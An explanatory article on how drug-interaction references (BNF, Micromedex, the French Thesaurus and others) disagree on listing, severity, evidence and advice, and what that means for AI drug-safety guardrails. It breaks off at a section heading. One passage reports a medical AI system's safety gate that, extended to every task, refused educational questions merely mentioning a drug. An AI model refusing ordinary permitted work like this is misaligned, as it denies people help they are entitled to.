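# When the drug references behind AI safety checks disagree

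## How an AI system checks a drug combination

A drug interaction is a change in a drug's effect, or a new harm, caused by taking another drug with it. *Similarity and consistency assessment of three major online drug–drug interaction resources* (Kontsioti, Maskell and colleagues, 2022) attributes around 1% of hospital admissions to interactions. Nobody can memorise all the risky combinations, so prescribers and pharmacists look them up in a reference, which is a maintained publication or database that lists interactions with ratings and advice. Pharmacists call this a compendium.

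AI systems that answer questions about medicines, review a doctor's orders or renew prescriptions (as one system does in a Utah programme) often check drugs against the same set of references. Those references differ on which combinations are dangerous, how dangerous they are and what to do about them. Whether a patient gets a warning can therefore depend on which reference the system uses.

### Two kinds of interaction

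In a pharmacokinetic interaction, one drug changes how much of another is in the body. A liver enzyme called CYP3A4 breaks down simvastatin, a statin that lowers cholesterol. The antibiotic clarithromycin inhibits that enzyme, so simvastatin builds up in the blood, and high levels can damage muscle. In rare, severe cases, which can be fatal, muscle fibres break down and release their contents, which may injure the kidneys. *Managing interactions between macrolides and statins*, from the Specialist Pharmacy Service of England's National Health Service, tells clinicians to stop simvastatin during a clarithromycin course. Azithromycin, a closely related antibiotic, does not inhibit the enzyme, and patients can usually take it with a statin.

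In a pharmacodynamic interaction, two drugs act on the body in the same or opposite directions, so their effects add up or cancel, even if the drug levels don't change. Opioid painkillers and benzodiazepines (sedatives such as diazepam) both depress the central nervous system, and together they can slow a patient's breathing until it stops. The US drug regulator, the FDA (2016), ordered its strongest label warning for the combination. It cited, among other evidence, a North Carolina study in which patients who received both drugs died of overdose at a rate of 7.0 per 10,000 person-years, against 0.7 for patients who received opioids alone. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so the study does not show that the second drug caused the whole tenfold difference. The FDA told prescribers to reserve the combination for patients with no adequate alternative, at the lowest dose and for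 the shortest time that works.

Most patients who take two interacting drugs come to no harm. Dose, age, other illnesses and genetic differences all affect the outcome, and Kontsioti and colleagues note that potential interactions far outnumber those that injure anyone. Any check will therefore raise some false alarms, flagging combinations that would not have harmed the patient. It may also miss a harmful interaction.

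### What a reference contains

The basic entry in a reference covers a pair of active ingredients, in either order. Pharmaceutical Press' *How to use drug monographs to safely prescribe drugs in combination* (2026) describes the entries in the British National Formulary (BNF), the standard prescribing guide in the United Kingdom. An entry describes what happens when a patient takes both drugs. It may also have a severity rating, for how bad the outcome could be, and an evidence rating, for how well the interaction is documented. The management advice for the prescriber might be to avoid the pair, monitor the patient or change the dose.

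Companies, professional bodies and public authorities all publish references. A company owns Micromedex, a subscription database common in American hospitals. A professional body maintains the BNF, and the French medicines agency maintains the Thesaurus, the official source on interactions for French clinicians. Their scales differ in wording and in what they measure, as the table shows. The table draws on Kontsioti and colleagues and on *Countrywide prevalence of critical drug interactions in Hungarian outpatients* (Somogyi-Végh, Ludányi and colleagues, 2019).

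| Reference | Publisher | Main scale, most serious first | What the scale grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| BNF | Professional body | Severe, moderate, mild, unknown | Outcome |
| Thesaurus | French regulator | Contraindicated, not recommended, precautions for use, take into consideration | Action |
| Micromedex | Company | Contraindicated, major, moderate, minor | Action at the top, mostly outcome below |
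| Lexicomp | Company | X (avoid), D (consider changing therapy), C (monitor), B (no action), A (no known interaction) | Action, with a separate scale for outcome |
| Drugs.com | Company | Major, moderate, minor, unknown | Both together |
| Janusmed | Stockholm's regional health authority | D (best avoided), C (manageable), B (uncertain), A (not relevant) | Both together |

Evidence ratings also differ between references. The BNF uses "theoretical" for an interaction that pharmacologists predict from sound principles. According to Kontsioti and colleagues, Micromedex uses the same word for an interaction that the documentation strongly suggests but that lacks good controlled studies. The Thesaurus has no evidence rating.

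Editors write these drug references for doctors, pharmacists and nurses. Pharmaceutical Press warns that the content on its platform is for readers with professional training and is unsuitable for patients. An AI system that advises patients directly shows them material written for professionals.

### The check, step by step

A guardrail checks what an AI system is about to say or do, then passes, changes, blocks or escalates it. Many guardrails have nothing to do with medicine, such as the one Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026) designed in *GuardianAgentBench* for AI agents that handle email, calendars and customer service. This guardrail intercepts each action before the agent carries it out, then passes it, blocks it or returns feedback so that the agent can try again. If the retries run out, it blocks the action permanently and alerts a person. A guardrail for drug interactions can work the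 same way, basing its decisions on a drug reference.

Suppose a patient takes Zocor for cholesterol, Ultram for pain and paroxetine for depression, and an AI system is about to recommend clarithromycin for a chest infection.

The guardrail first collects the drug list from a health record, the patient or a prescription. In *An Offline Smartphone Check for Drug Interactions and Past Reactions*, Abdullah and Mamun (2026) built a phone application for rural clinics in Bangladesh. These clinics keep no outpatient records, so the application reads the drugs from a photograph of a handwritten prescription. In a test on 89 legible lines that named a brand in its dictionary, it accepted the right ingredient for 36% and a wrong one for 2%, and left the rest for the doctor to confirm or read. In a simulated consultation, it mistook a syrup called Napa for morphine and issued three false warnings. The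 choice of drug reference does not affect this step and cannot correct a wrong list.

Next the guardrail converts brand names to active ingredients, such as Zocor to simvastatin and Ultram to tramadol. American software can use RxNorm, a standard vocabulary from the US National Library of Medicine that links its drug names to those in Micromedex and other commercial databases. The choice of reference can change the result because a lookup succeeds only if the reference covers the ingredient under a name the software can match. When Kontsioti and colleagues collected their data, the epilepsy drug levetiracetam was missing from the Thesaurus, and the antihistamine rupatadine was missing from the interaction entries in Micromedex.

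At first, only 39% of the ingredients in Abdullah and Mamun's drug dictionary appeared in their interaction table. Removing salt names and reconciling synonyms, such as acetaminophen and paracetamol, raised the figure to 61%. They then added a second national registry, which included many vitamins, minerals and vaccines that the table lacked, and the figure fell to 52% in the finished application. The application displays "Good to go" when it has identified every drug, no confirmation is pending and no check has raised a flag. An ingredient missing from the table can't raise an interaction flag, so the application can display this message without having checked that ingredient for interactions.

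The third step is to work out the pairs. Each of *n* ingredients can pair with *n* − 1 others, which counts every pair twice, so there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. The patient's four drugs make six pairs, and ten drugs would make 45. A combination tablet counts once for each ingredient. The choice of reference does not affect this step. Checking drugs in pairs can miss a side effect that three or four drugs each add to a little, so Pharmaceutical Press advises prescribers to read the full entries for all of a patient's drugs together.

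The guardrail then looks up each pair, which it may do in a local table or a commercial database. Publishers now market access to such databases to AI agents, as in Wolters Kluwer's *Exploring MCP* (2026). The result can depend heavily on the reference used, because each one lists different pairs. The table in the Bangladeshi application, which derives from the research database DrugBank, holds 190,421 pairs, about five times as many as Kontsioti and colleagues extracted from the Thesaurus. A reference can also omit a pair that others treat as serious. Niacin with a statin, which raises the risk of muscle breakdown, was "severe" in the BNF and "major" in Micromedex but had no entry in the Thesaurus.

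A language model can replace the table. In *DART* (2025), one model summarises the parts of Italian regulatory drug documents that concern interactions, and another uses the summaries to rate the interaction between each pair of drugs as absent, minor, moderate or major. The choice of documents still matters, but the model now assigns the severity rating.

The guardrail then compares the severity rating with a threshold set by its builders. Suppose they have it act on the top two levels of any scale. Paroxetine blocks the enzyme that converts tramadol to its active form, which weakens the pain relief, and the combination also raises the risk of serotonin syndrome, a dangerous excess of serotonin activity. Kontsioti and colleagues found that this pair was rated "severe" in the BNF and "major" in Micromedex, so the guardrail would act with either reference. The September 2019 edition of the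 Thesaurus put the pair at its lowest level, "take into consideration", so the guardrail would let it pass. The French agency raised the rating to "not recommended" in 2020, and the guardrail would act if it used that edition.

Some entries have no severity rating to compare with the threshold. According to SPS, the BNF lists pharmacodynamic interactions without a severity or evidence rating. Opioids with benzodiazepines are one example, so the builders need a separate rule for unrated entries. The table that Abdullah and Mamun used has no severity field, so their application showed pantoprazole (a stomach-acid drug) with vitamin D3 as prominently as it would show a life-threatening pair.

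Finally, the guardrail blocks the recommendation, attaches a warning, escalates the case to a person or lets the recommendation through. Management advice matters as well as severity, since "stop the statin for a week" and "never combine" call for different responses. Kontsioti and colleagues found that the BNF gave no management advice for 56% of the drug pairs that appeared in all three of their references. A guardrail that used only those BNF entries could often report a danger but not suggest a remedy.

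Developers must also decide when the guardrail should run. *MDIA* (2026) describes a system of cooperating medical AI models with a drug-safety gate. Before the system writes a document, the gate checks drugs against the patient's condition and either refuses the task or inserts a warning. When the developers extended the gate to every type of task, the system's score on a sample of 50 medical tasks fell by 13.8 percentage points because the system began refusing educational questions that merely mentioned a drug.

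A guardrail can use more information about a patient than a list of their drugs. In *MedGuardBench*, Khosravi, Wen and colleagues (2026) train models that read 20 facts about a patient, including kidney function, allergies and current drugs, and return a verdict of safe or unsafe with the reasons. Their example is ibuprofen, which is fine for a healthy adult but dangerous for someone on the blood thinner warfarin.

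### Measuring agreement with kappa

Researchers who compare references, or the people who grade AI answers, often report a number called kappa. It measures agreement between two raters beyond what chance would produce. Suppose references A and B each sort the same 100 pairs into "flag" and "do not flag":

| | B flags | B does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| A does not flag | 20 | 50 | 70 |
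| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

They agree on 20 + 50 = 70 pairs, so observed agreement is 0.70. But A flags 30% of pairs and B flags 40%, and two raters who flagged at those rates at random would still agree fairly often: on a flag with probability 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12, and on no flag with probability 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42. Chance agreement is 0.54. Kappa divides the agreement above chance by the most that was possible above chance:

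kappa = (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) ≈ 0.35

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance level, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. The correction for chance matters most when flags are rare. If each reference flagged 5 of the 100 pairs and only one pair was flagged by both, they would agree on 92 pairs, but kappa would be about 0.16.

Kappa also requires both raters to have judged the same items. References mostly list the pairs that interact, so a researcher has to decide whether a missing entry means "safe" or "not assessed", and that choice affects kappa. Kontsioti and colleagues mostly report overlap instead. One of their measures, the Jaccard index, divides the number of pairs in both sets by the number in at least one. For the flagged pairs in the table above, it is 20/50, or 0.40. Khosravi and colleagues use Krippendorff's alpha, which is related to kappa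 but can handle more than two raters. They report an alpha of 0.98 for their medical annotators' verdicts of safe or unsafe.

### Five policies for references that disagree

The builders of a guardrail can deal with conflicting references in five ways:

- They can rely on one reference and follow its ratings.
- They can apply the union rule, which flags a pair if at least one reference flags it.
- They can use a consensus list, a short list of pairs that an expert panel has agreed deserve an alert, or do not.
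- They can choose escalation, which hands each conflict to a person with the authority to decide it.
- They can show the disagreement to the user, with the rating from each reference side by side.

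## How much the references disagree

The references conflict often enough for the choice between these five policies to matter. When researchers pool the pairs from several references, they usually find that only 5% to 20% of the pairs appear in all the references. The references also differ on severity, evidence and advice for the pairs they share, although some studies count in a way that exaggerates the disagreement.

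Omissions and severity ratings affect whether a guardrail acts, and management advice affects the instructions the user gets. Evidence ratings also matter when builders use them to filter out poorly documented warnings.

### Whether a pair is listed

Kontsioti and colleagues compared every drug pair in the BNF from June 2018, Micromedex from August 2018 and the September 2019 edition of the Thesaurus. They found 121,351 pairs in all, of which 78% appeared in only one reference, 16% in two and 5.7% (6,970 pairs) in all three.

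The references disagree partly because they cover different drugs. Micromedex had interaction entries for 1,967 ingredients, about twice as many as either of the others, probably because the BNF and the Thesaurus include only medicines licensed in their own countries. Kontsioti and colleagues made a fairer comparison by keeping only the 690 ingredients that all three references covered, which left 44,719 pairs. The share listed in all three rose to 15.6%, and the share listed in only one fell but was still 56%. The BNF was the most inclusive and was the only source for a third of these pairs, compared with 13% for Micromedex and 9% for the Thesaurus.

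The result looks quite different if a missing entry counts as a judgement that the pair is safe. The 690 shared ingredients can form 237,705 pairs, and about 193,000 of those appear in none of the three references. Counted this way, all three references agree on 84% of possible pairs. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, can be worked out from the same counts. Two of the references, chosen at random, agree on an average of 89.4% of pairs, and chance would produce 82.0%:

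kappa = (0.894 − 0.820) / (1 − 0.820) ≈ 0.41

So three guardrails, each using a different one of these references, would usually agree on a random pair, because usually none of them would give a warning. On pairs where at least one did give a warning, they would usually disagree.

Each reference had gaps that are hard to justify clinically. The BNF had no entry for bupropion with methylphenidate, although both make seizures more likely. The Thesaurus had none for ondansetron with sunitinib, although both prolong the heartbeat's QT interval and so raise the risk of a dangerous heart rhythm. Micromedex had none for voriconazole with tadalafil, although voriconazole raises the body's exposure to tadalafil.

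Commercial databases from a single country differ about as much. Fung, Kapusnik-Uner and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of three commercial knowledge bases for detection of drug-drug interactions*, compared Micromedex with First DataBank and Multum, two other databases used in prescribing software. Of the 8.6 million drug pairs they counted, 79% were in only one database and 5% were in all three. They counted each strength and form of an ingredient as a separate drug, so ingredients sold in many strengths and forms have a large effect on these percentages.

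A reference can also list thousands of pairs that hardly any patient takes, so other researchers have started from real medication lists. In *Screening for severe drug-drug interactions in patients with multiple sclerosis*, Hecker, Frahm and colleagues (2022) took the medication lists of 627 German patients and checked them against Stockley's (a British reference), Drugs.com and the Swiss database MediQ. They found 1,684 different pairs, of which 18.9% were in all three. In *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy*, Shareef, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) checked 130 prescriptions from a hospital in the United Arab Emirates against Micromedex, Lexicomp and Drugs.com. Every patient was taking an anticoagulant, a drug that slows blood clotting, and the average patient took nine drugs. The three references together listed 1,143 pairs, of which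 107 were in all three.

Two further studies looked up every interaction that the references list for one class of drug. *Drug-drug interactions with oral anticoagulants* (Coumau, Gaspar and colleagues, 2024) compared three databases used in Switzerland, Lexicomp, MediQ and Pharmavista, for six anticoagulants, and counted interactions with food, herbs, alcohol and tobacco as well as drugs. The most recent data come from *A comparison of five different drug-drug interaction checkers* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2025), which searched Micromedex, Lexicomp, Epocrates, Medscape and Drugs.com in July and August 2025 for six antidepressants of the same class as paroxetine. Depending on the antidepressant, between 12% and 20% of the interacting drugs appeared in all five. For paroxetine, the figure was 13% of 1,084 drugs.

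| Study | Date of data | References | Pairs in at least one | In only one | In all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fung and colleagues | Published 2017 | First DataBank, Micromedex, Multum | 8.6 million (clinical drugs) | 79% | 5% |
| Kontsioti and colleagues, all ingredients | 2018–2019 | BNF, Thesaurus, Micromedex | 121,351 | 78% | 5.7% |
| Kontsioti and colleagues, shared ingredients | 2018–2019 | BNF, Thesaurus, Micromedex | 44,719 | 56% | 15.6% |
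| Hecker and colleagues | 2020 | Stockley's, Drugs.com, MediQ | 1,684 | 53% | 18.9% |
| Coumau and colleagues | 2021–2022 | Lexicomp, Pharmavista, MediQ | 2,496 | 64% | 13.2% |
| Shareef and colleagues | Prescriptions from 2023 | Micromedex, Lexicomp, Drugs.com | 1,143 | 70% | 9.4% |

The table has no clear trend over time, and the studies differ too much in drugs and references to reveal one.

All these studies drew their pairs from the references, but two others chose the pairs first and then looked them up. In *Assessing Consistency of Drug-Drug Interaction-Related Information Across Various Drug Information Resources* (2021), Shariff, Sridhar and colleagues had a committee of doctors and pharmacists pick 50 pairs that patients in the United Arab Emirates commonly take, then checked them in eight references. The number of pairs listed as interacting ranged from 17 in the textbook *Drug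 Interactions Analysis and Management* to 44 in PEPID, a bedside database, with 21 in the BNF and 27 in Micromedex. Some of this spread may be due to the references' ages, since the study used a 2010 edition of Stockley's and a 2014 edition of the textbook alongside current databases.

*Evaluation of drug information resources for interactions* began with a literature search for interactions between medicines and drugs of abuse, and experts reduced the results to 159 pairs. Of the seven references tested, Lexicomp covered the most pairs, with 43%. Micromedex covered 18%, and *Drug Interactions Analysis and Management* covered only one pair. This is a specialised group of interactions, but the results show that references can all miss the same ones. Comparing the references with each other would not reveal those gaps.

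These differences change how often a user sees a warning. When Fung and colleagues applied their three databases to a set of real prescriptions, First DataBank would have produced 25 alerts per 1,000 prescriptions, Multum 84 and Micromedex 145. Multum would have produced fewer alerts than Micromedex even though it held slightly more pairs. *Potential Drug Interactions in Adults Living in Manaus* reports a survey of 752 adults in the Brazilian city who took at least two medicines. Of these, 43.8% had a potential interaction according to UpToDate and 30.2% according to Micromedex.

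For patients who take many drugs, the references differ mainly in how many warnings they give. Shareef and colleagues found at least one interaction in 85% of the prescriptions they studied with Micromedex, 88% with Lexicomp and 88% with Drugs.com. But Micromedex listed about six interactions per prescription, Lexicomp nine and Drugs.com ten.

### How severe the interaction is

In the autumn of 2001, Abarca, Malone and colleagues collected the drug interactions that at least one of four references placed in its highest class of severity or importance. They found 406, according to *Compendia disagree on drug-drug interactions*, a news report on their study. Nine were in the top class of all four references, 35 in three, 71 in two and 291 in only one. The rate of full agreement, 2.2%, reflects two kinds of disagreement, because a reference could either omit an interaction or give it a lower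 rating.

Agreement does not show that the references are right, either. David Juurlink, a physician and pharmacologist in Toronto who reviewed the results for the news report, saw a "disconnect from clinical reality" in the pairs that three or four references had placed in the top class. The table omitted several combinations that he said regularly bring patients to hospital, such as ACE inhibitors (a group of blood pressure drugs) with diuretics that make the body retain potassium. Malone accepted that there was no gold standard for judging the ratings.

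To measure disagreement about severity alone, a study must exclude the drug pairs that some references omit. Fung and colleagues found more agreement than disagreement in the severity rankings of their three databases, especially for contraindicated pairs, and concluded that earlier studies had overstated the variation. All three databases also covered more than 99% of the alerts from a US government list of highly significant interactions.

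A study from Bangkok supports them. *Comparison of potential drug-drug interactions with metabolic syndrome medications* covers 84 drugs from a hospital's list in April 2019. Micromedex listed 724 interacting pairs and Drugs.com listed 1,122. Together they listed 1,285 different pairs, so 561 were in both. The two databases gave the same severity for 481 of those 561, or 86%. The study's headline figure is only 37% because it counts all 1,285 pairs, and nearly all of the disagreement it reports comes from pairs that only one database listed.

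Other references agree much less, even on the pairs they share. Of the 318 pairs that Hecker and colleagues found in all three of their references, 55 (17%) had the same severity rating in each. Most of the disagreement comes from MediQ. Stockley's and Drugs.com gave the same rating to 60% of the pairs they shared, but MediQ matched either of them on less than a quarter, usually because it rated the pair lower. MediQ rated 110 pairs mild that Stockley's rated severe.

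One of Hecker and colleagues' patients took citalopram for depression, mitoxantrone for multiple sclerosis, ondansetron for nausea and solifenacin for an overactive bladder. Stockley's rated all six pairs of these drugs as severe. Drugs.com and MediQ also rated citalopram with ondansetron as severe, but Drugs.com rated citalopram with solifenacin as severe and MediQ rated it as moderate. Neither of them listed the three pairs that included mitoxantrone. Of the 627 patients, 221 had at least one pair that some reference rated as severe, but only 11 had a pair that MediQ rated as severe.

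In other comparisons, Micromedex is the outlier because it tends to give high ratings. Shareef and colleagues compared three databases, which had 107 drug pairs in common. Micromedex rated 65 of these pairs as major, Drugs.com 24 and Lexicomp 17. A guardrail that acted only on major interactions would flag almost four times as many of these pairs if it used Micromedex instead of Lexicomp. The three databases gave the same rating to 39 pairs, 29 of them moderate and ten major, and kappa was 0.16. The ratings were still positively correlated, most strongly between Lexicomp and Drugs.com, so the databases partly agree on which pairs are worse even though they use different thresholds for "major".

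Xu and colleagues found the same tendency in 2025. Micromedex listed 457 drugs as interacting with paroxetine and put 441 of them in its top two classes, which the researchers grouped as severe. The other four checkers each rated between 90 and 136 drugs as severe. Of the 524 drugs that at least one checker rated as severe, only 20 were severe in all five.

Kontsioti and colleagues treated "severe" in the BNF and the top two levels in Micromedex and the Thesaurus as critical. Of the 6,970 pairs in all three references, 82% were critical in Micromedex, 52% in the Thesaurus and 43% in the BNF, and 25% were critical in all three. If critical ratings had been assigned at random in those proportions, about 19% of pairs would have been critical in all three, so the agreement is only a little better than chance. The combination of the antifungal flucytosine and the cancer drug cytarabine, for example,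 was rated "severe" in the BNF but at the lowest level in the other two.

Coumau and colleagues found more agreement on high-risk interactions (kappa 0.398) than on moderate (0.047) or low-risk ones (0.051). *Categorical Analysis of Database Consistency in Reporting Drug–Drug Interactions for Cardiovascular Diseases* recommends this kind of breakdown because a single overall figure can hide such differences. But even for high-risk interactions, unanimous ratings were rare. Of the 275 interactions that at least one of the three Swiss databases rated as high-risk, all three agreed on 12. Among Shariff and colleagues' 50 common pairs, all eight references rated two as severe: ketoconazole with simvastatin, and glyceryl trinitrate (a heart drug) with sildenafil.

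Some of the measured disagreement depends on how researchers translate one scale into another. Coumau and colleagues counted Lexicomp's level D ("consider therapy modification") as moderate. *Herbal medicine use disclosure, database-flagged potential herb-drug interactions*, a study of patients in Vietnam, counted it as major. If Micromedex rates a pair major and Lexicomp rates it D, the two agree under the Vietnamese scheme but disagree under one that counts D as moderate.

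Measured agreement also depends on the statistic used. Xu and colleagues used Gwet's AC1, an alternative to kappa that works better when most items fall into one category. Coumau and colleagues calculated both on the same ratings and got 0.131 for kappa and 0.324 for AC1. A reader who compared a kappa from one study with an AC1 from another could therefore mistake the effect of the formula for a difference between references.

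### How good the evidence is

Fewer comparisons cover evidence ratings, partly because many references don't have them. Drugs.com and the Thesaurus have none. Of the three databases in Coumau and colleagues' study, only Lexicomp defined levels of evidence. The BNF rated the evidence for 31% of its pairs.

Where ratings do exist, they match poorly. Kontsioti and colleagues used the Jaccard index to compare each evidence category in the BNF with each one in Micromedex. The best match, between "study" in the BNF and "theoretical" in Micromedex, had an index of 0.047. The values are low partly because many drug pairs in a category are missing from the other reference. Still, it is odd that the interactions the BNF bases on formal studies overlap most with a Micromedex category for interactions without good controlled studies. Kontsioti and colleagues note that Vitry's 2007 comparison of four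 references had already found inconsistent systems for grading evidence.

Shareef and colleagues found no significant difference between the evidence ratings of Micromedex and Lexicomp for the 107 shared pairs, and describe the two as relatively consistent. The totals are similar. Micromedex rated the evidence as excellent for 8 pairs, good for 38 and fair for 61, while Lexicomp rated it as excellent for 9, good for 28, fair for 68 and poor for 2. But the two databases gave the same rating to only 49 pairs, which is about how many would be expected to match if the ratings were assigned at random in these proportions. Kappa is therefore close to zero. A guardrail that suppressed warnings with only "fair" evidence would suppress a similar number of warnings with either database, but often different ones.

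The references agree more on how an interaction works. Coumau and colleagues found only 16 interactions with conflicting explanations among those that at least two of their databases classified but rated differently. One database might attribute the effect to a change in drug levels and another to combined effects on the body, or one might give no mechanism. Shariff and colleagues report a kappa of just 0.122 for mechanism, but they counted a drug pair missing from a reference as a separate answer and gave two references the same code only when their information was identical. Omissions and gaps in the text therefore lowered the score along with real contradictions.

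Kontsioti and colleagues also found that the weaker the evidence for a pair in either the BNF or Micromedex, the more likely the other was to omit it.

### What to do about it

On some measures, the references disagree most about management advice, which is what matters most to someone who has to act on a warning. Shariff and colleagues report a kappa of 0.036 for management across their eight references, compared with 0.174 for severity and 0.188 for clinical effects. The same strict coding lowers all three figures.

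One example is taking digoxin, a heart drug whose toxic dose is close to its helpful dose, with captopril, a blood pressure drug. Three references, including the BNF, documented no interaction. The other five described a rise in digoxin levels, which two rated as mild, one as moderate and two as severe. Medscape advised caution. Micromedex, PEPID and Stockley's advised measuring digoxin levels and reducing doses where possible. Drugs.com added a list of symptoms for the patient to report, such as nausea and disturbed vision. Depending on which reference it used, an AI system might tell the patient nothing or explain how to recognise digoxin poisoning.

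Shareef and colleagues sorted the advice for their 107 shared pairs into five categories:

| Advice | Micromedex | Lexicomp | Drugs.com |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action needed | 1 | 13 | 4 |
| Monitor only | 40 | 74 | 71 |
| Adjust the dose or schedule | 23 | 4 | 18 |
| Use with caution | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Avoid or substitute | 25 | 16 | 14 |

The three databases gave the same category of advice for 35 pairs, and for 30 of those the advice was "monitor only". Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.06. For amiodarone, a heart-rhythm drug, taken with clopidogrel, which helps prevent clots, Micromedex advised avoiding the pair, Drugs.com advised monitoring, and Lexicomp advised that no action was necessary.

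The categories create some of this disagreement. Lexicomp and Drugs.com had no shared pairs under "use with caution", so the 18 that Micromedex listed there could not match. The researchers also put Lexicomp's "therapy modification" under "avoid or substitute", although modifying a therapy can mean lowering the dose. As a result, digoxin with amiodarone counts as a conflict. Micromedex and Drugs.com advised a lower dose of digoxin, and Lexicomp advised modifying the therapy, which may mean the same thing in practice. Shareef and colleagues acknowledge that such mappings could substantially affect their results.

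Among the pairs in all three of their references, Kontsioti and colleagues found that agreement varied by type of advice. It was fairly high for monitoring, adjusting doses and taking the drugs at different times. When the BNF advised separating the doses, Micromedex did too in 88% of cases. Agreement was moderate for "avoid" and low for using a pair with caution or waiting for one drug to clear the body before starting the other. The researchers labelled the BNF and Thesaurus sentences by hand but used a text classifier for most of those in Micromedex, so some mismatches may be labelling errors.

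References can also give the same advice despite different severity ratings, or different advice despite the same rating. The interaction between the painkiller diclofenac and the anticoagulant rivaroxaban was rated major in Micromedex, moderate in Drugs.com and minor in Lexicomp, but the advice in all three was monitoring. The interaction between apixaban, another anticoagulant, and a combined tuberculosis treatment was rated major in all three, but the advice was to avoid the combination in Micromedex and Lexicomp and to monitor the patient in Drugs.com. A guardrail that compared only severity ratings would report a conflict in the first case, even though the user would do the same thing whichever reference was right. In the second, it would report agreement and miss the disagreement over whether to avoid the combination.

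### Paroxetine with tramadol

Paroxetine and tramadol show how these disagreements can occur together in one pair, and how they can change. The two drugs are one of the 5.7% of pairs that Kontsioti and colleagues found listed in all three references.

The severity ratings were far apart. The Thesaurus used "take into consideration", while Micromedex used "major" and the BNF used "severe", its level for outcomes that may be life-threatening or permanent. An outdated Thesaurus can't explain the difference, because the French edition was from September 2019, more than a year after the researchers collected the British and American data.

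Evidence ratings could not settle the matter, because the Thesaurus doesn't give any. Its severity ratings also serve as advice to French prescribers, and the low rating, "Take into consideration", leaves the decision open. A doctor in Paris who looked up the pair in late 2019 would have found a reminder to weigh the risk, while a doctor in London using the BNF would have found its most serious warning.

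In 2020 the French agency moved the pair up two levels, to "not recommended". If Kontsioti and colleagues had used that edition, they would have counted the pair as critical in all three references.

Kontsioti and colleagues say that major updates to the references are uncommon, but this one reversed the practical meaning of an entry within a year. A guardrail that stores a local copy of the 2019 table would keep applying the old rating until someone replaced the file.

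## Why the references disagree

Editors at two references can study the same pair of drugs carefully and still publish different entries. Their scales may grade different things, and they may accept different kinds of evidence. One may rate a whole class of drugs where the other rates each drug separately. They may also write for different countries or revise their entries in different years, and commercial publishers have a legal motive to include doubtful pairs. Studies of patients could in principle show which entry is right, but few can separate harm caused by the combination from harm caused by either drug alone or by the illness.

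### Scales that grade different things

Anti-inflammatory painkillers such as diclofenac can cause acute kidney failure in patients who also take thiazide diuretics, a group of blood pressure drugs. Kontsioti and colleagues found that the BNF rates this combination "severe" and Micromedex rates it "major", but the Thesaurus rates it "precautions for use", its second-lowest level. The editors may agree about the risk but grade different things. Kidney failure is a severe outcome, so a scale that grades outcomes puts the pair near the top. A scale that grades the required action puts it lower if doctors can control the risk with precautions. As with paroxetine and tramadol, a guardrail that acts on the top two levels would let the combination pass only if it used the Thesaurus.

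Scales that grade outcomes can also have different thresholds. In the BNF, "severe" means the result may threaten life or do permanent damage. In Micromedex, "major" also covers interactions that may need medical intervention to prevent serious harm, which is a lower threshold. That may be one reason 64% of the pairs in Micromedex were "major" but only 25% of those in the BNF were "severe".

French law prohibits combinations that the Thesaurus lists as contraindicated, the top level of its scale, according to *Contraindicated drug–drug interactions and associated adverse drug reactions* (Laval, Goutelle and colleagues, 2026). The next level, "not recommended", lets a doctor prescribe the combination after weighing the benefit against the risk. An editor who moves a pair of drugs between these levels changes what doctors may legally prescribe, even without new evidence about the outcome.

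The lowest level can mislead too. Kontsioti and colleagues put 65% of the BNF's pairs in its bottom category, "unknown", which is for predicted interactions with too little evidence to guess the outcome. Software that converts the levels to numbers would rank these pairs below "mild", although some could turn out to be severe.

Some references rarely give ratings. In *Evaluation of resources for analyzing drug interactions* (2016), Patel and Beckett looked up 100 interactions in seven references. The printed edition of Stockley's gave a severity for 1% of the interactions it covered, and the textbook *Drug Interactions Analysis and Management* for 3%. The other five did so for at least 97%. One of those five, the database Clinical Pharmacology, stated how well documented the interaction was in only 1% of cases. Anyone who assigns a rating where a reference gives none has to make a judgement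 that its editors did not make.

### What counts as evidence

Companies test most new drugs one at a time. *Propensity score‐adjusted three‐component mixture model for drug‐drug interaction data mining* points out that trials before approval also limit which other medicines participants may take, so these trials detect few interactions. Editors therefore have to decide how to handle pairs that nobody has tested together.

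The BNF includes interactions predicted from laboratory experiments or from the behaviour of similar drugs, and labels them "theoretical". About 17% of its pairs have this label. It uses "anecdotal" for interactions known from one or a few case reports. Micromedex gives its weakest grade to pairs that are poorly documented but where pharmacology still gives clinicians reason to suspect an interaction. About 20% of its pairs have this grade.

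A small difference in how editors treat predicted interactions can add or remove many pairs at once. Suppose 20 drugs inhibit a liver enzyme that breaks down 100 others. Editors could then use pharmacology to predict up to 2,000 interactions, though researchers may have tested only a few dozen. One editor might list them all and another only the tested ones. This would fit Kontsioti and colleagues' finding that poorly documented pairs in one reference are more often missing from the other.

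A pair can also be rated severe on weak evidence. According to *Clinical Relevance of Drug–Drug Interactions With Antibiotics* (van Staa, Pirmohamed and colleagues, 2022), the BNF rates the interaction between digoxin and macrolides, the antibiotic class that includes clarithromycin, as severe on anecdotal evidence. An editor who required a controlled study might leave the pair out. The paper adds that the BNF does not routinely publish the evidence behind its warnings, apart from short labels such as "anecdotal". Outsiders therefore often can't tell whether two editors read the same study differently or relied on different studies.

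### Drug classes, doses and routes

Some entries in the Thesaurus cover a whole class, such as beta blockers. Kontsioti and colleagues gave each drug the rating for its class, or the highest rating if there were several. But drugs in one class can behave differently. If an entry warned against taking macrolides with simvastatin, it would cover azithromycin, which does not block the enzyme that clarithromycin blocks. A reference that rated each drug separately could agree with the Thesaurus about clarithromycin but not azithromycin.

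A rating may also apply only at certain doses or by certain routes. Laval and colleagues used Thériaque, a French hospital database that applies the Thesaurus, to check the drugs given to children in a Lyon hospital. It raised 709 flags for contraindicated combinations, of which 468 depended on a condition that the software did not check. Erythromycin, for example, was contraindicated with several drugs only if the child received it into a vein. The researchers could use medical records to check the condition for 446 of these flags, and it was not met for 76 (17%). These included all 33 flags for a soluble form of aspirin with an anticoagulant, because the aspirin doses were too low for the contraindication to apply.

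A guardrail that stores one rating per pair would block all 709. A study that compares references pair by pair can make a similar mistake by reporting a conflict when one editor rated an injection and the other a tablet.

### National licensing and update dates

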